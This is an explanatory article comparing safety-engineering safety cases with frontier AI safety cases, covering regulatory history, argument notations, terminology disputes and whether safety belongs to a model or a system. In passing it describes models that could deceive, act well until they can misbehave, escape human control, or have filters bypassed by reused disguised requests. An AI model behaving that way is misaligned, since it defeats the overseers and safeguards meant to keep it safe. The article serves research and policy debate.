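# Safety Engineers on General-Purpose AI: Assurance Proposals and Critiques of Frontier AI Safety Cases

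## What is a safety case, and who writes them for AI?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. British industry has relied on safety cases for about sixty years, first in nuclear power and later for oil platforms, railways, military equipment and tall blocks of flats. Since 2024, researchers who study severe risks from the most capable AI models have proposed writing safety cases for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, which developers build without a particular final system in mind. Engineers from the older safety-critical industries share the aim but object to much of the researchers' approach, and have proposed their own methods.

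### The standard definition

Many writers define a safety case in wording taken from Defence Standard 00-56, which the British Ministry of Defence writes into contracts with its suppliers. Issue 8, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), requires a contractor to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". This must be "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

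The closing phrase limits the claim to a particular use and setting. A safety case for a helicopter, for example, can cover only certain missions in certain conditions. The Ministry of Defence warns that a function that is harmless in one setting can lead to hazardous behaviour in another.

Test reports alone do not meet the definition either, because someone must still explain why the tests justify the conclusion. Contractors must use diverse evidence so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. They must also do engineering work that could uncover counter-evidence, meaning results that could refute a safety claim.

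The duty lasts as long as the system does, so engineers call a safety case "through-life". In ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry advises its project teams to begin the work at the concept stage, when the safety case can still influence the design. At a milestone, a manager or regulator usually reads a safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at that point.

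### The accidents behind the rules

In 1957 a reactor making plutonium at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The accident led to the first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which reviews practice in six British industries, traces the nuclear safety case to that 1959 Act and its 1965 revision. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the adoption of nuclear safety cases to 1965.

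The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases a generation later. The Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, quote the first, which was that the operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, writing as head of the new offshore safety regulator, stressed that inspectors would have to accept each safety case. The older onshore rules only required companies to supply information. Barrell also repeated Cullen's view that responsibility lies first with the operators, and described preparing a safety case as a way for them to understand their own risks.

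Railways followed in 1994, after a fire at King's Cross station, a derailment at Clapham and privatisation. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996.

The most recent sector is housing. After a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017, Dame Judith Hackitt reviewed the building regulations for the government, and the Building Safety Act became law in April 2022, as the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities recounts in a later consultation. In England, whoever is principally accountable for a residential building of at least seven storeys or 18 metres now writes a safety case report on fire spread and structural failure. Under the official guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, the report should give the likelihood and consequences of each accident scenario, and an explanation wherever the owners have not acted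 on a recommendation.

### Goals in place of prescribed means

This history reflects a shift from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, by Penny, Eaton and colleagues, illustrates the difference with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put up a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires only that people do not fall off. Under the goal-based rule, the owner may choose a rail, a hedge or a locked gate, but must then show that the choice works, usually with a safety case.

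Habli and colleagues argue that developers and operators are better placed than a regulator to decide how to meet a goal, and that in a fast-moving industry detailed rules risk falling behind the technology. Sujan and colleagues add an older complaint, that a company could satisfy every prescribed requirement without properly understanding its risks. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, Issue 3 of Defence Standard 00-56 stopped mandating specific processes in January 2005 and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments.

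In Britain the goal is usually to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle goes back to a 1949 court case over the death of a National Coal Board employee. Barrell notes that the burden of proof stays with the company.

Reviewers have a harder job under goal-based regulation. An inspector can measure a rail in a minute, but judging an argument takes expertise that regulators often lack. Sujan and colleagues also found that industries had adopted safety cases because the idea seemed sound, without measured evidence of their effect.

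### One small argument in two notations

Suppose the owner of the cliff opens a footpath along the top and has to show that it is safe. Researchers at the University of York developed a diagram language for such arguments, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Its current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN a "goal" is a claim, something true or false, and a "solution" is a pointer to an item of evidence. The footpath argument might run as follows:

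- Goal 1: The path is acceptably safe for walkers in daylight.
  - Context: The path is 800 metres long, and staff lock the gates at dusk.
  - Strategy: Argue over each way in which a walker could fall.
    - Goal 2: A walker who slips or leans at the edge stays on the path.
      - Solution: Load test of the railing.
    - Goal 3: The ground under the path does not give way.
      - Solution: Geologist's survey of the cliff.
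      - Assumption: The cliff erodes no faster than it has over the past ten years.

On the page, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles, with arrows running down from each claim to whatever supports it.

The second common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has fewer kinds of symbol. The three goals become three claims. The argument linking the top claim to the two below it is that a walker can fall only by going over the edge or by the edge collapsing, so excluding both is enough. CAE usually also puts an argument between a claim and its evidence. Under the second claim, the owner might write that the railing held twice the force of a crowd leaning on it and is too high for anyone to topple over, then put the load test below that. In GSN, the owner can instead put the test directly under the goal and leave the reasoning to a note. GSN also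 has separate symbols for context and assumptions, which CAE users often write into the claims.

A critic can challenge specific parts of either version. For example, a critic could point out that some walkers will climb over the railing to take photographs. The strategy was meant to cover each way of falling but left this one out, so the owner must add a claim or narrow the top claim. Real safety cases are far larger, and in the petrochemical industry the reports often run to several hundred pages.

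### Two communities

Two groups of people now write safety cases for AI, and they started from opposite ends.

Assurance researchers come from the safety-critical tradition. With conventional software, an engineer can trace a safety requirement down to the code that meets it. Machine learning breaks this link because the system learns its behaviour from data. The Ministry of Defence concedes that tracing may not be possible in this case and asks contractors for alternative arguments. Much of the field has spent years developing those arguments. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, point to published work on a neural network that detects pedestrians and a system that recommends sepsis treatment in intensive care, and to guidelines for cars, healthcare and aviation. The researchers use the term downstream assurance for work like this, where they know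 what the model is for and what will surround it.

Frontier AI safety researchers, who work at AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits, begin with the model and its capabilities, before anyone has settled on a use. This approach is called upstream assurance. They worry about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who are critics of this work, date the surge of interest in safety cases to 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) made safety cases a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since brought them into their safety policies.

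### What the frontier works propose

Much of the later frontier work takes its vocabulary from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a safety case more narrowly than the defence standard does, as a rationale that AI systems in a particular setting are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. "Unlikely" means that the estimated probability over a stated period of deployment is below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

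They set out six steps, modelled on established methods of failure analysis. Developers first define the systems and the setting, then turn "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Next, they justify their assumptions about the setting and divide the whole into subsystems. Finally, they assess each subsystem alone and then what the subsystems might do in combination. The arguments used in these assessments fall into four types.

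In an inability argument, developers argue that the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A red team, whose members play the attacker, works out how users or the AI itself might cause it. The team then designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. Developers train the model further on these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the capability. The conclusion holds only if the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think this assumption could be difficult to justify, since outsiders may connect the model to supporting software that the team never tried.

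A control argument is that the system cannot cause the catastrophe given the control measures around it.

In a trustworthiness argument, developers accept that the system could do great harm but claim that it will consistently behave as intended. This claim is hard to support because deployment differs from testing. Rare inputs may trigger behaviour that no tester saw, and a model might behave well only until it finds a good opportunity to misbehave.

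In a deference argument, developers show that AI advisers are trustworthy and at least as reliable as human decision-makers, then rely on the advisers' conclusions about other systems.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four types in this order as AI grows more powerful. They rate sixteen example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and scalability to very powerful systems, and none receives the top rating on all three. They also recommend that regulators review each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and turn safety cases into hard standards where appropriate.

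At the AI Security Institute, Goemans and colleagues developed the inability argument into a safety case template for cyberattack risk. Developers fill in the template's claims and evidence for a particular model. It is written in CAE, and Feakins and colleagues trace it directly to the four types above. One of its claims is that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, focus more on what a safety case contains and who uses it. They name four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They illustrate these with an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to show that the model's risk is acceptable, with the limit set at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is one of inability, so the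 developer must show that the model lacks particular dangerous capabilities. Evidence comes from capability tests, outside experts and red teams. The scope includes one allowance for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and another for further training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as a sketch of what a safety case might look like, and do not claim that it would be sufficient.

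In their account, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to release the model. They also relate safety cases to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. A framework may set a capability threshold above which the company must add safeguards. A safety case applies to one system, and it has to justify the threshold and show that the system stays below it.

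Hilton and colleagues (2025), also at the AI Security Institute, link the safety case to risk assessment and cover steps both before and at deployment. They divide the work into components, such as a safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They also list open research problems, including how far current training methods reward deceptive behaviour.

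## Do the two communities mean the same things by safety, hazard and risk?

Assurance researchers and frontier AI safety researchers share much of their vocabulary but mean different things by several of the words. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge caution over "safety", "security", "hazard", "confidence", "risk" and "model" in particular. Bloomfield and Rushby both work on the assurance of critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

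Engineers take many of their definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for committees that write safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Frontier AI safety researchers have no such common guide, so the table is based on how they and the AI companies use the words.

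| Term | Assurance researchers | Frontier AI safety researchers | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Usually a low enough chance of catastrophe | Real: which harms count |
| Security | Protecting a system from its environment | Protecting model weights from theft; sometimes also preventing misuse | Mostly verbal |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm in a given setting | Often a dangerous capability | Partly real: whether the setting matters |
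| Risk | Probability of harm combined with severity | Often the same, but sometimes relative to other companies' models | Real: what counts as low, and who decides |
| Threat model | Who might attack the system, and how | How a model could bring about serious harm | Verbal |
| Capability | Ability to carry out a specified course of action | Anything a model can do, intended or not | Verbal |
| Alignment | No standard term; the nearest is a system requirement | Goals and behaviour that match human values | Real: whether a model's goals are a credible source of harm |
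| Control | Measures that reduce the risk from a hazard | Measures that hold even if the model works against them | Mostly verbal |
| Model | A simplified description of how something works | A trained neural network | Verbal |
| Assurance | Justified confidence | Often testing and good development practice | Mostly verbal |

### Differences of wording

"Model" is the simplest case. To an engineer, it means an abstract description, such as a diagram of a reactor's cooling system. When Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers need validated models, they are asking for better descriptions of how a system behaves. One of their complaints is that nobody yet has a detailed description of this kind for neural networks.

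Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a capability in systems engineering is the ability to carry out a specified course of action under a set of requirements. Frontier AI safety researchers also use the word for abilities that nobody specified and that testers discover after training. Engineers use "control" to mean controlling a hazard, for example by fitting a relief valve, while frontier AI safety researchers use it to mean trying to control a model that might resist.

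In the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, "assurance" means "justified confidence in safety". Bloomfield and Rushby find that much discussion of AI assurance is about general good practice, such as testing and disciplined coding, with too little analysis of hazards in a specific setting. A company could follow all of these practices and still lack grounds for confidence in safety.

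### Safety and security

For Bloomfield and Rushby, safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. A gas leak at a chemical plant is a safety problem, and an intruder in the plant's control computers is a security problem. The security problem can lead to the safety problem if the intruder opens a valve.

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, separates safety from security by intent instead. Unintended harm is a safety accident or incident, and harm that someone causes maliciously is a security event. The two tests give different results for misuse, a central concern of frontier AI safety research. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a weapon, the harm is a security matter by intent, but a safety matter by direction because it passes from the system to the outside world.

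Official usage is also unsettled. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, defines "security mitigations" as safety measures that keep outsiders from stealing or altering model weights. Readers can understand either convention if a document lists the harms it covers.

### One Chinese word for both

Chinese computer scientists usually translate both "safety" and "security" as *anquan* (安全). Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), argues that this obscures a distinction engineers need. For example, "security-informed safety" becomes something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". Zhao proposes reserving *anquan* for safety and translating "security" as *anbao* (安保), which Chinese officials already use for the protection of people and institutions. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors could add the new term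 beside them.

Zhao's main example is a safety case for a self-driving car, which claims that the developer has dealt with every identified hazardous scenario. A reviewer might doubt this because an attacker could get past the signature check on software updates and change how the car perceives the road. This doubt is about security, but it would defeat the safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough and never request evidence about the signature check.

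The example is hypothetical, and Zhao reports no real review that went wrong in this way. Zhao also concedes that the established terms are hard to replace because they appear in laws, textbooks and professional qualifications. Still, the example shows how a problem of wording alone could leave a gap in the evidence. English speakers have two words, but they run the same risk when they use "AI safety" for everything.

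### Hazards and threat models

In security work, a threat model describes who might attack a system and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for "the specific ways that models might pose threats", so the AI is the source of harm rather than the target of an attack. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a threat model in this second sense corresponds to a hazardous event in Guide 51.

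Frontier threat models match engineers' terms closely enough to be useful, but not exactly. A frontier threat model usually describes a whole sequence in which a person with certain skills gets help from an AI model, builds something and uses it. Engineers would divide this into a hazard, one or more hazardous events and the resulting harm, because they might be able to break the sequence at each point. Feakins and colleagues blur this division in their worked example, which lists "CBRN capabilities" (the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) as a hazardous event. By the definitions they quote, a capability is a potential source of harm, and so a hazard. The hazardous event would be someone obtaining working instructions.

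Habli gives a much narrower example of a hazard, in which a car's vision system misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. An engineer can estimate how often that happens and its consequences, which is much harder for a capability described without a specific setting.

Some writers also confuse hazards with harms. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, described one paper's taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards. The difference matters because engineers look for hazards to remove them before harm occurs.

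### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, has made the most sustained case against borrowing these terms. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, begins with alignment. A system requirement states what a system should do to satisfy someone's intentions or needs. Aligning a model with human values is therefore a system requirement, and meeting it does not make the system safe. Safety engineers also ask what harm a system could cause while doing exactly what its makers intended. For a self-driving car, they would derive a separate safety requirement, to prevent collisions, from the requirement that describes the car's function.

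As Khlaaf says, an aligned model may be unsafe, but Khlaaf's conclusion that alignment is not even a part of safety goes further than the argument supports. Khlaaf's own account of safety includes harm from failures to meet an intention, and a misaligned model could cause such harm by pursuing a goal its developers never wanted. Feakins and colleagues accordingly list "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, among their hazardous events.

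Khlaaf also objects to how AI companies use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI companies use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting the model, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. Khlaaf also considers threat modelling the wrong tool for harms that a system inflicts on others, because security specialists developed it to protect the system itself.

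Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West later described "safety revisionism", in which AI companies and safety organisations replace established terms with vaguer ones. They are most concerned about military buyers. A defence official who sees the term "safety case" may assume that the supplier has followed military standards, and so could approve a system that only looks safe. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise Google DeepMind for describing a robustness target as "set based on a safety case". Engineers first set the target by analysing how much risk society will tolerate, then use the safety case to show that the system meets it.

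Google's April 2026 version comes closer to the engineering sense, defining a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. But the company still decides what is acceptable, which is the more serious part of the complaint. Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that third parties governing all relevant developers would probably be the best judges of whether a safety argument is adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases.

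### Integrity levels and capability levels

Engineers grade protective functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). They first work out how often a hazardous event would occur without protection and how often they can tolerate it. The ratio between the two determines how reliable the protection must be. Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and a burst is tolerable once every 20,000 years. A relief valve must then cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most 0.05% of the times it has to open. This falls within SIL 3, which covers failure rates from 0.01% to 0.1%. SIL 1 covers 1% to 10%, and SIL 4 covers 0.001% to 0.01%.

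Software fails because of mistakes in design, not because it wears out as a valve does. Khlaaf explains that a higher level for software therefore means developers must use more rigorous methods.

The AI companies define their levels by what a model can do. Google sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) by tracing the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifying the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. A model reaches one of these levels when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a nonprofit evaluator's comparison of company policies, shows that capability thresholds are common across the industry.

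Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) describe the response to a capability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the ASL Standards were sets of technical and operational measures. The 2026 policy keeps the levels only for protections already in place, such as ASL-3's filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for more capable future models, and now sets out the arguments a developer should have to make.

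Feakins and colleagues see a potential analogue to SILs in both schemes. As with SILs, greater potential harm calls for stronger protection. Google, for instance, recommends a security level for each CCL in its AI research category. But a CCL describes the source of danger. In the tank example, reaching one is like discovering that the tank can burst, which gives no information about the valve. ASLs are closer to SILs because they concern protections, but they specify measures without setting a permitted failure rate.

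A developer could try to measure such a rate by counting how many dangerous requests get past a filter. The rate would be less informative than a valve's, because an attacker can keep trying until one request works and then reuse it. Another difference is that industry standards define SILs, while each AI company writes its own thresholds. Feakins and colleagues think shared standards for frontier AI would help, although engineers have long had reservations about SILs.

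### "The risk from this model is low"

Suppose a developer makes this statement and a hospital is considering the model for summarising patients' notes. An assurance researcher would expect the statement to refer to the hospital's system. The researcher would also expect a list of hazards, such as a summary that leaves out an allergy, with the probability and severity of the harm from each, a record of how the hospital has reduced each risk, and the name of someone who has accepted the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask for separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are, where being 95% confident means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

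A frontier AI safety researcher would expect threat models and capability tests. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of its thresholds poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute much to a severe outcome. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover more, including the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it.

AI developers may also call a risk "low" relative to the risk from other models, whereas an engineer would not consider a tank safer because a neighbouring factory has a worse one. Google's assessment of misuse can consider what other public models can do, on the grounds that releasing one more similar model adds little risk. Anthropic permits a comparable "marginal" argument, but its reports must still acknowledge when a model's risk is significant in absolute terms, and its board must approve a decision that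 depends heavily on the comparison.

A compliance manager might understand the sentence in yet another way. In some management standards, risk means an effect on the organisation, whether good or bad. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that tracks AI standards, contrasts this sense of risk with the one used in product safety.

So the statement can be true for one reader and false for another. A model far below every capability threshold might leave allergies out of its summaries often enough to endanger patients. A model that could help someone make weapons might still be a low-risk part of the hospital's system if staff can use it only for summaries.

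### Which harms count

Assurance researchers also disagree among themselves on this last point, and better definitions would not settle it. Habli notes that system safety has traditionally dealt with physical injury and then property damage, and has more recently added psychological and environmental harm. Habli thinks discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy also deserve systematic attention, whether or not they belong under "AI safety".

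Bloomfield and Rushby want a wider scope that includes unemployment, poorer work and declining trust in institutions, all of which mediocre AI could cause without any malicious user. A minor risk may become intolerable when millions of people face it. Khlaaf and Myers West regard claims about models undermining human safeguards as speculative, so they would exclude some of the frontier researchers' concerns.

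Feakins and colleagues accept those concerns but question the threshold for harm that frontier researchers use. They ask whether training a model towards the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage could reach billions of dollars. A sycophantic model, which tells users what they want to hear, might cause psychological harm well below that threshold.

The companies reply that they deal with other harms elsewhere. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for the rest. Google likewise presents its framework as one part of a wider set of safety practices. This division of work is reasonable, but a usage policy is a set of rules, not an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

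## Can a general-purpose model be judged safe apart from the system that uses it?

Assurance researchers conclude from cases like the hospital's missing allergy information that safety is a property of a system in its environment, and that nobody can judge a model safe on its own. Frontier AI safety researchers reply that some capabilities are dangerous wherever the model runs, and that a model can do harm inside the company that builds it before anyone outside uses it.

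### Safety as a property of a system

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as a mechanism together with its environment. The hazards all lie in the environment, where the mechanism's actions have consequences, so an assessor who knows only the mechanism has no hazards to analyse. Aviation regulators work on this principle. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

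Good coding and testing do not replace this analysis of the setting. Bloomfield and Rushby compare them to high-quality metal in an aircraft part, which is desirable whatever the part is for.

Even well-made components can fail in combination. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls a 1990s project in which researchers built a system from parts that other programmers had designed for reuse and documented in good faith. The parts exchanged messages in incompatible ways, and several were each built to run the program's main loop. Testing any one part alone would probably have missed both problems.

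The system also includes the way a supplier delivers updates. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed configuration file, which caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines, including some in hospitals, banks and airlines. According to Shaw, the company had validated its code in February and had since released only new data. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in products that rely on another company's language model. The supplier may update the model at any time, so the product's owner cannot assume the version it assessed is the one running.

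### From environment to assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the engineering of critical systems in eight steps. For an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude, they run roughly as follows:

1. **Environment.** Engineers describe the aircraft, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people who will use the system.
2. **System requirements.** They state what effect the autopilot should have, such as keeping the aircraft within a certain range of the chosen altitude.
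3. **Hazard analysis.** They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. **Safety requirements.** They set acceptable failure rates and other limits. In a civil aircraft, for example, no single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure.
5. **Requirements validation.** They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A remedy can add a hazard of its own, as a fire suppression system does if it might fail, so they repeat the earlier steps until the results settle.
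6. **System specification.** They describe how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new hazard here sends it back to the systems engineers, who may have to reopen step 5.
7. **Implementation and verification.** They build the autopilot and show that it satisfies the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** They argue that all this work, as actually carried out, justifies the main safety claim.

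According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, analysis and testing. They trace the failures to step 5, and often to mistakes in the steps before it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Its designers had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of that sensor failing, and two of the aircraft crashed.

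Judging by this record, the most dangerous mistakes are about how a system will behave in use, which is what the developer of a general-purpose model knows least about.

### The steps a model developer cannot complete

Steps 1 to 5 depend on the application. To carry them out for a tool that summarises patients' notes, someone has to know who reads the summaries, how hurried they are and whether anyone checks the original record. The model's developer knows none of this, and people may also be using the same model to draft contracts and plan holidays. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the application's developers must carry out these steps. They suggest asking which general claims about a model would help those developers most.

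Steps 6 and 7 are hard because the model is a learned component, so engineers cannot verify it by tracing requirements down to code. Developers rely instead on tests and red teaming, which Bloomfield and Rushby think provide very low confidence.

Unknown uses and learned components are separate problems, and many products have only one of them. The makers of a pedestrian detector for a particular car cannot fully explain its neural network, but they know which roads it will be used on. The makers of a conventional database cannot foresee all its uses, but they can specify what it does and check that it works as specified. A general-purpose model has both problems. The hospital can describe its wards but knows little about the model, and the developer knows more about the model but cannot describe the wards, so neither can complete the eight steps alone.

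Bloomfield and Rushby find that one proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", comes closer to their process. In this 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier checks an AI system against a formal safety specification and a model of the world. By Bloomfield and Rushby's count, this covers steps 1, 4 and 7. It does not explicitly address hazard analysis, requirements validation or the assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts of the process.

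A developer that doesn't know how its model will be used could assume the worst application. Bloomfield and Rushby think the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit do this in effect, by assuming hostile users, highly hazardous applications and catastrophic consequences. They call the approach plausible but complain that nobody has explained the choice of cases. Another well-known study looked at healthcare, law and education and found very different hazards, such as unfair treatment.

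Nuclear engineers face a similar difficulty and handle it with "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami. If a plant can withstand the worst credible event of each kind, it should also withstand the lesser ones. For AI, it may be hard to list enough kinds of event because the dangers differ in so many ways. A model that refuses every request for help with weapons could still omit an allergy. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to also work through the eight steps for some representative applications.

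### Upstream and downstream

Each community may still find the other's methods useful. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) ask what each could borrow. Their downstream example is a self-driving car, which engineers assess for a defined range of road layouts, speed limits and weather. Their upstream examples include a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

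Common mode failure, in which a single cause defeats several protections at once, is one idea that upstream researchers could adopt. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a separate filter, and each misses one such request in a hundred. If they failed independently, only one request in 10,000 would get past both. But if the same disguise gets requests past both, the rate could be close to one in a hundred. Upstream researchers' findings about a model's limitations could in turn inform a hazard analysis downstream, for instance when a company adapts a language model to plan voyages for autonomous ships.

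McDermid and colleagues fit dangerous capabilities into engineering practice by treating them as a common cause failure or a "particular risk". In aviation, particular risks are threats, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, that can damage several systems at once. The designers of every aircraft have to consider them. Habli and colleagues adopt the comparison and explain that such failure conditions are a problem whatever the application.

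The comparison gives upstream work a definite but limited role. Every aircraft designer must consider bird strikes, but the damage depends on the aircraft's layout. Similarly, a capability that upstream testers discover should go on the hazard list of every product that uses the model. The hospital would still have to find out whether staff could reach that capability through its summarising tool.

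McDermid and colleagues also discuss how carmakers already divide this work. A supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", a part designed against assumed requirements, and the carmaker then checks whether those assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. A model developer could state its assumptions in the same way, but it would have far more possible uses to cover.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

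Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that a system can be safe without proof that the AI inside it is safe. In their main example, a car's AI interprets camera images to provide smooth cruise control, while a separate function prevents collisions using only radar or lidar and some simple rules. Engineers have to assure the simple function and show that the AI cannot interfere with it. If the AI behaves oddly, the simple function intervenes more often, which makes the car less reliable but no more dangerous.

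Winther and Fredriksen also argue that trying to make the AI itself safe would constrain it and waste some of its potential. They confine their argument to physical systems such as vehicles and industrial plants, where a few measurements can often show that danger is near, as when radar detects an obstacle. No equally simple sensor can detect a misleading summary of a patient's notes.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, extend the contrast to language models. They observe that as AI takes over more of a system, developers stop asking how to use it safely and instead try to make the AI itself trustworthy. They think this reverses the right priorities.

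They arrange systems by how much of the work AI does. A self-driving car contains a lot of conventional engineering, so its designers can treat the AI as an untrusted component and check it from outside. A logistics system has a specific purpose, from which engineers can work out the possible harms and the level of assurance they need. Makers of products that are little more than a wrapper around a language model often expect to build the protections into the model itself, but training leaves a huge number of defects, each of them rare. AI does the most work in general assistants, which can do almost any task a person does at a computer. It is difficult even to specify a correct answer for these assistants, let alone check for one.

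Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that regulators focus on the deployed system and its application, and require safeguards such as external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses. They also say developers should give those who build on a model access to the assurance evidence and a way to attach their own checks. They call aligning opaque models an intractable problem and urge people to stop attempting it.

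This last piece of advice goes further than their argument supports. They accept that improving a model by internal tuning is "welcome and necessary", though insufficient, and they expect that the external checks on a language model will often need more AI. The people who build those checks will want reliable models too, so work on the models cannot stop.

Others have since made similar complaints. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard, argues that talk of "AI safety" treats the technology as a system when it is only a component. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety category error* (2026) quotes his advice: "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." *Safe for Whom* (2025) finds that most safety evaluations test a model's responses to isolated prompts without considering who is using it or for what. It warns that the resulting scores often fail to predict how a deployed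 product will perform.

### Capabilities that matter in any setting

The engineers' principle works best when harm comes from a failure, such as a missing allergy or an unexpected dive. But a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions for making a biological weapon has not malfunctioned. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, for the most general systems, hazards may come from a system's capabilities and not from AI failures.

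Assessing each application separately can miss such a hazard. Suppose a thousand companies build products on the same model and each writes a sound safety case for its own product. An attacker can still use another product whose owner took no precautions. If the developer has published the model's weights, the attacker can run a private copy, which has no system owner to write a safety case. Only someone who looks at the model as a whole can notice the danger.

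The developer may also be the only one able to reduce the risk easily. Feakins and colleagues mention changing a model's pretraining to limit its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That would protect every product later built on the model, and a hospital could not do it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* makes the general point in reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of AI hype who had written that AI safety is not a model property. It accepts that many interventions belong in the system or its setting, but argues that some work best in the model and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

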